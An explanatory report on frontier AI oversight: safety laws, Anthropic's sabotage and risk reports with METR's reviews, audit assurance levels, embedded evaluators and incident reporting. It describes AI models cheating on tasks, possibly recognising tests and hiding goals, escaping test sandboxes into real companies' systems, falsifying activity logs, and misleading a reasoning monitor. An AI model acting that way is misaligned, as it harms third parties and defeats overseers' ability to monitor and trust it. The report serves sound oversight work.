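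The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A company that hasn't signed the code still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and states how far outsiders took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, is due to take effect on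 1 January 2027.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | The framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| What it files | The full framework and model reports, with the AI Office | Summaries of risk assessments for models it uses internally, with the state's emergency office | Details of the company and its owners, with a new state office |
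| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three also require developers to report serious incidents. Neither American law sets a maximum level of risk. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, while a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has accused Anthropic of responding to this incentive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his complaint that the company had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

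### Anthropic's sabotage report and METR's review

The most detailed public arguments of this kind are Anthropic's reports on sabotage, which it defines as "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". In 2025 the company argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

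Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It considered eight ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company's systems or distorting decisions inside governments. It also made four general claims about the model, each of which METR graded in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

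| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous hidden goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on its secret reasoning and long-term planning make serious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |
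| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Yes |

METR's doubt about hidden goals also weakens the claim above it in the table, because finding no evidence of such goals isn't very reassuring if the model could hide them.

METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of the company's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the removals were reasonable, although it would have published part of one passage. The removed passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

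METR's main objection was that the model may have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests. Anthropic generated fresh scenarios for each run, but METR expected the model to recognise these as artificial too. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model noticed and how that affected its behaviour.

METR also knew of bad behaviour that made it doubt how much the tests would catch. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, it found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the set-ups and checks differed. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a software task is very different from sabotage, but METR thought the tests could have missed other, possibly worse, behaviour.

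The other major dispute was about what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had initially said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them. METR recommended replacing the survey with proper tests.

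Private information sometimes counted in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

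METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised the report. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues from its updated review. It agreed with the overall conclusion of both versions of the report, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer in March could reasonably use that evidence, but it couldn't have supported the decision to release the model because it didn't exist yet.

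Anthropic had the right to veto the review. METR reports that the only redaction reworded one minor issue and didn't affect any major conclusion. Readers still have to consider whether Anthropic would have vetoed a review that called the risk unacceptable.

METR was more critical of another argument Anthropic made in February, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, and METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report alone. It accepted the claim because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

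The argument was also out of date by the time METR finished. METR (2026) notes that it covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covers its models up to 15 July, including one it had no plans to release. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) is laid out much like a safety case. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and a section on limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

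One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Each piece of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. If models have been recognising tests for some time, for example, both the experience with earlier models and the new tests could be misleading.

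Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because of incidents involving its models during cybersecurity tests. Its report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent, since Anthropic develops Claude.

METR reviewed two parts of the report and had very different access for each. For the part on misalignment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

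METR also saw extensive company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The dispute seems to be about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that Anthropic told the public the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

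In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and perhaps a good reason for safety too. But without the evidence, the public can't do much to check the conclusions and has to trust METR's judgement.

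### Looking for support instead of flaws

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. The usual example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

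In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe, a danger created by design changes decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about two years before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but presented the work as finished. In his view, a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

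The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that this is a general problem, because people who have to prove that a system is safe tend to notice what supports that conclusion. She thinks they should look for ways the system could be unsafe instead.

Anthropic's reports contain some signs of the same tendency. The company followed up with the five employees whose answers suggested that Opus 4.6 was more capable than the company believed. If it didn't question the other 11, it could only have found mistakes that overstated the model's capability. METR also discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised survey results in the February argument about automated research. That mistake hardly matters by itself, but it also made the model look less capable. Neither case shows that anyone meant to mislead. A team that expects a low result probably just checks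 a high one more carefully.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers and written lists of doubts can correct for this. METR's work supports that reply, since METR found both survey problems and got Anthropic to revise its sabotage report. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check the work properly. A reviewer helps only if it reads the evidence and is willing to say no. The Nimrod documents also showed the open hazards, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the work anyway.

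A list of open doubts is therefore much more useful if the developer decides in advance which ones would stop a release. In the biology case, the developer could have written before the trial that the result wouldn't count unless most participants kept using the model throughout. It would then have had to discard the result when the logs showed that too few had, even if it liked the answer.

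## Independent audits of AI developers

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judged arguments that Anthropic had chosen to make. An auditor of the whole company also looks for what the company has left out, such as a powerful model that only its staff use.

### How an audit differs from a model evaluation

Developers have let outsiders test individual models for years. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of abilities such as hacking, deceiving overseers and planning laboratory work. These tests could show what GPT-5 was able to do, but not whether OpenAI had a more capable model in-house, how well it protected its model weights, or who could have stopped the release.

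*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the auditor two jobs, to check whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true and to judge its systems and practices against standards. These standards can come from the law, industry practice or the developer's own policies. Both jobs require information that the developer doesn't publish.

The auditor examines three areas together to avoid abstraction errors, where a correct finding about one part misleads people about the whole. The first is the company's models and systems, including unreleased versions and the filters around them. The second is its computing hardware, including how much there is, how secure it is and what runs on it. The third is governance, which covers who decides on releases, how the company handles incidents and whether staff tend to cut corners.

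Examining a developer's governance also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. If the person who wrote a safety report gets a bonus for an early launch, the auditor has good reason to check its figures more carefully.

The paper recommends that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broad social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, so an auditor could give a developer an excellent report while AI was doing serious damage of that kind.

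### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The level doesn't measure how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, that its safety committee followed company policy when it approved the release, and that the company has no stronger model that it uses only internally.

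Level 1, or limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor tests the model through a programming interface, can switch off its safety filters and read its written reasoning, and gets some internal information about the system. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not ones that take unusual skill to bring out. The auditor can notice if the committee's paperwork contradicts the policy, but not if the paperwork is inaccurate, and has to take the third claim entirely on trust. In the paper's example of a level 1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

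At level 2, moderate assurance, the audit lasts months and covers the company's practices and one or more of its systems. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, removes all of the model's safeguards and checks that the model it tested is the one customers get. It also reads records of decisions and interviews staff from several departments, so it might discover, for example, that a committee approved the release before biology tests had finished. It can then determine whether the company followed its release rules for this model. But it still assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so a company determined to hide a stronger model could probably do so.

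Level 3, high assurance, is meant to catch most concealment. Several auditors work with the company for years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any process or decision. They also track how the company uses its computing power. Suppose the company has 100,000 AI chips, or 9 million chip-days over 90 days, and its records account for 94% of that time. Idle or broken chips could explain the remaining 540,000 chip-days. But if the last major model took 500,000 chip-days to train, the company could also have used that time to train another one secretly, so the auditors would have to investigate. This level of assurance still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

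At level 4, very high assurance, auditors assume that a company with plenty of money and skill is trying to cheat. They make unannounced inspections, use hardware that can prove what it has been running, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several independently chosen teams check the same things. The paper's example is an agreement between the United States and China, where neither government would accept the other's word. Even then, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

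| Level | Length | Rough cost | When the paper expected it to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

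The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 it described the top two levels as not yet feasible, and its dates for reaching them depend on heavy investment starting soon. It placed the best practice of late 2025 at level 1, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest examples. Three of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, so they weren't neutral judges of that review. But the rating isn't flattering, since the paper says some other industries wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

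*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It acknowledges that level 2 audits would leave deliberate deception largely undetected. Level 2 is a reasonable goal if the main danger is carelessness, but a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release may have a strong motive to hide a problem.

### What each kind of access reveals

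An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the released model does when asked | Internal models, and abilities that filters or refusals hide |
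| Internal documents and records | Contradictions between public and private claims, and unreported incidents | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | What employees don't know or are afraid to say |
| Model internals | Signs that a model is hiding an ability or recognises a test | Problems elsewhere in the company |

Testers with access only to the public interface can't easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. A version trained to answer every request gives a better idea of what could happen if the safeguards failed.

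Internal documents can show that a developer's public statement was less cautious than its private one. METR found such a gap by comparing the public and internal versions of Anthropic's August report. Documents can mislead if the people who write them aren't honest, so interviews are a useful check. For example, interviews may reveal that a policy gives the safety team a veto but nobody has ever dared to use it.

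Auditors with access to a model's internals can study the numbers it computes as it runs, or retrain it to see whether hidden abilities appear. This could help them detect models that behave well only because they recognise a test. But methods for reading a model's internals are still immature, so finding nothing suspicious is only weak reassurance.

The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is too late. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor's training. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the argument is sound because a test just before release can't prevent harm that has already happened.

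Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, because an auditor could leak trade secrets or thieves could steal the model's weights from the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team reads secret documents in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. The auditor needs some privacy as well, because a company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says auditors should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors already do.

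### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The company announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six employees of the evaluator METR now have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

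Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating shows what this kind of access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

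METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its calculation from Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9, but including other developers' models reduced that to 1.4. METR had access to internal data but still couldn't determine whether the speed-up was modest or enormous.

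The work had several features of a level 2 audit, including its length, the interviews and the use of computing records. But it answered only one question, about the pace of research, and didn't examine the company's safety practices as a whole. Anthropic's redactions also left readers little means of checking the conclusion.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that comparing METR to bank supervisors is badly misleading, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR itself discloses the social ties. It also accepts free use of developers' models, though it took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration work.

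Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can use the law to make the bank change. METR can only publish its findings, which still gives it some influence because Anthropic would look very bad if it threw METR out after an unfavourable report. But this influence is weakest when it is most needed, because a company hiding something serious might prefer a week of bad press to being found out.

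### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject and terms.

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. They will test four claims: that training doesn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it.

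METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training.

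Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work could well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as independent confirmation that they are safe.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
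|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Company's control over the report | Some required redactions, no veto | Redaction requests, and limits on using staff discussions | Redaction requests, and no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before OpenAI fixes it, but a long delay could keep the public from learning about a risk until the model is in wide use.

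Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses several limits on the pilot. Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish anything about it. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, this restriction could keep the most important results from being published.

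The arrangement has some good safeguards. Transluce isn't accepting payment, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there. The committee could therefore act on a finding that the public never sees, but outsiders couldn't tell if it chose not to.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered the team to skip a test, and no document mentions the order. If OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, and Apollo can still use the engineer's tip to look for other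 evidence. But the rule makes interviews much less useful for exposing problems that people avoid putting in writing.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks OpenAI hasn't provided the employee-level access Altman promised. Transluce's description seems to support this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

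These arrangements also don't fit well into the four assurance levels, which assume that an audit gets broader as it gets deeper. METR may learn far more about one OpenAI training run than a level 1 auditor would, but very little about the rest of the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, about five weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI said it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

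The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is true without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have a legitimate reason to punish someone who reveals secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But whichever account is true, the dismissals could make an auditor's work harder, because employees who aren't sure what they may discuss with METR will probably say less, and the auditor won't know what they left out.

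*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels for employees to report problems to auditors. For these to work at OpenAI, the company would have to state clearly what employees may tell auditors and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Some reports name Elon Musk's other company, xAI, in place of SpaceX.

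*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the four layers of control set out in the two-page document. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then separately assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

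The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord mentions that governments may eventually want to turn its measures into law.

The original document had no dates. The White House published a timetable on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

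| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force, and try to have independent directors meet to check compliance |

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could therefore sign a contract without knowing which standards it will audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so one with easy standards could get a favourable report more easily than a stricter competitor. The timetable has no deadline for completing the audits.

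Under this wording, one company could pay a firm to read its policies for three weeks, another could give a team full access for a year, and both could say they had hired an external auditor by the deadline. Naming a minimum assurance level would remove much of this ambiguity, and level 2 would be a natural choice for the leading companies.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI, wants clearer rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be hired to judge them. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the auditors' own work.

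Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN similarly argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

Both firms would get more business if the rules required accreditation of the kind that established firms already hold, and a small nonprofit such as METR might find it harder to compete. The gap they describe is real, though, and *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for accreditation and a body to oversee auditors. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so people on both sides of this potential rivalry want rules.

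A firm that has spent decades checking financial or security controls knows how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but may not notice that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers who study models may notice this but not know how to check a company's procedures. Desai accepts that neither background is enough for every part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do itself.

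Agreeing on such rules will take longer than the few weeks left before the first deadline. In the meantime, each company could publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work, the assurance level and any access it refused the auditor. Customers and regulators could then at least distinguish a three-week review of company policies from an audit that spent a year inside the company.

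## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Even a thorough audit describes a company and its models only as they were at the time. Afterwards, the developer may update a model, a customer may connect it to new tools, or people may start using it for tasks nobody tested it for. Someone therefore has to monitor the system in use, decide which changes call for a new assessment, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

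### Watching a system in use

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale. Under the European Union's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The Commission was supposed to set out the plan's contents in a binding act by February 2026, but the European Union has since replaced that act with guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

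Suppose the CV screener was right 90% of the time when it went on sale. Each month, recruiters judge 200 recent applications, drawn at random from many different jobs, without seeing what the software recommended. The company investigates if the software's recommendations match theirs on fewer than 86% of the applications. If the software's accuracy has dropped to 80%, the check has about a 98% chance of catching the problem in the first month. If it has dropped only to 85%, the chance is about 60%. If accuracy hasn't changed, the company still has roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

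The sample has to include rejected applications. Employers normally learn only how the people they hired turned out, so their feedback would include almost nothing about good candidates the software rejected.

Logs help the company trace a mistake to a particular version or input. Under the Act, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for hiring, since the record may no longer exist if an applicant complains after eight months.

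### Changes that trigger a new assessment

Under EU law, a change to a system after sale is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If someone other than the provider makes such a change, such as an employer who retrains the CV screener to choose staff for redundancy, they become the provider of that version and take on the legal duties. The original company must then give them the information and technical access they need.

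This trigger works only if someone changes the system. If most applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the screener could become much less accurate while its code stays the same, and only monitoring would reveal the problem.

California's SB 53 (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) gives developers more discretion. They must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" frontier model, but the law requires large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. A developer that sets a high threshold can make many changes without publishing a new report.

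### What developers have to report

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns. The main reporting regimes differ greatly in which incidents they would catch.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California's SB 53 | OECD framework |
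|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same | Mainly death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception by a model | Actual harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
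| Recipient | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Whoever adopts the framework |
| What becomes public | No automatic publication | No automatic publication | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Depends on who adopts it |
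| In force in December 2026 | Not in practice | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |

Industry has criticised the EU's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". If the CV screener illegally discriminated against women, that could be a serious incident even though nobody was physically hurt.

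The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

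Like conformity assessment, this duty has no practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same start dates for incident reporting as for those rules.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The Commission has a separate reporting template for these models. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

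SB 53 covers far less. Theft of model weights or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. Members of the public can also file reports through a confidential portal run by the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, part of the state's emergency office (Cal OES).

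The OECD's framework, published in February 2025, is a template with 29 criteria for describing incidents, including who was harmed and what the system was doing. It doesn't require anyone to report incidents, but it could make reports from different countries easier to combine. The European Commission wants its rules to align with the OECD's work.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped running them the same day. By 24 July it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations'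 systems.

In the tests, the models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. The next day, European Commission officials told reporters that Anthropic and OpenAI had each informed them before going public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters.

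In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered some runs that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as these four. It disclosed the fourth on 9 September.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It admitted it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have made a similar mistake in the most worrying case, because the model's reasoning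 persuaded the monitor that the target was simulated.

A fast first report is therefore useful for warning people but less reliable about causes, so it makes sense that SB 53 lets a developer file an amended report. METR also agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with permission to discuss confidential matters with Anthropic's staff.

### Which duties applied

SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report any of the four incidents. Nobody was known to have been hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, also reports that the law didn't cover the incidents.

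California's emergency office said on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in had not met the threshold either, but that case is less clear. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring, though the state could still argue that it didn't materially increase catastrophic risk.

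The EU's duty for general-purpose models is the most likely to have applied to Anthropic. Unauthorised access to personal data, for example, could breach European privacy law, depending on whose data it was. Anthropic has signed the code of practice, so if the incidents counted as serious breaches, the five-day deadline would have run out on 29 July. The officials didn't say when Anthropic told them, and they were still considering whether to "follow up more formally". One of the models was an internal research model, which the Act may not cover because Anthropic hadn't put it on the market.

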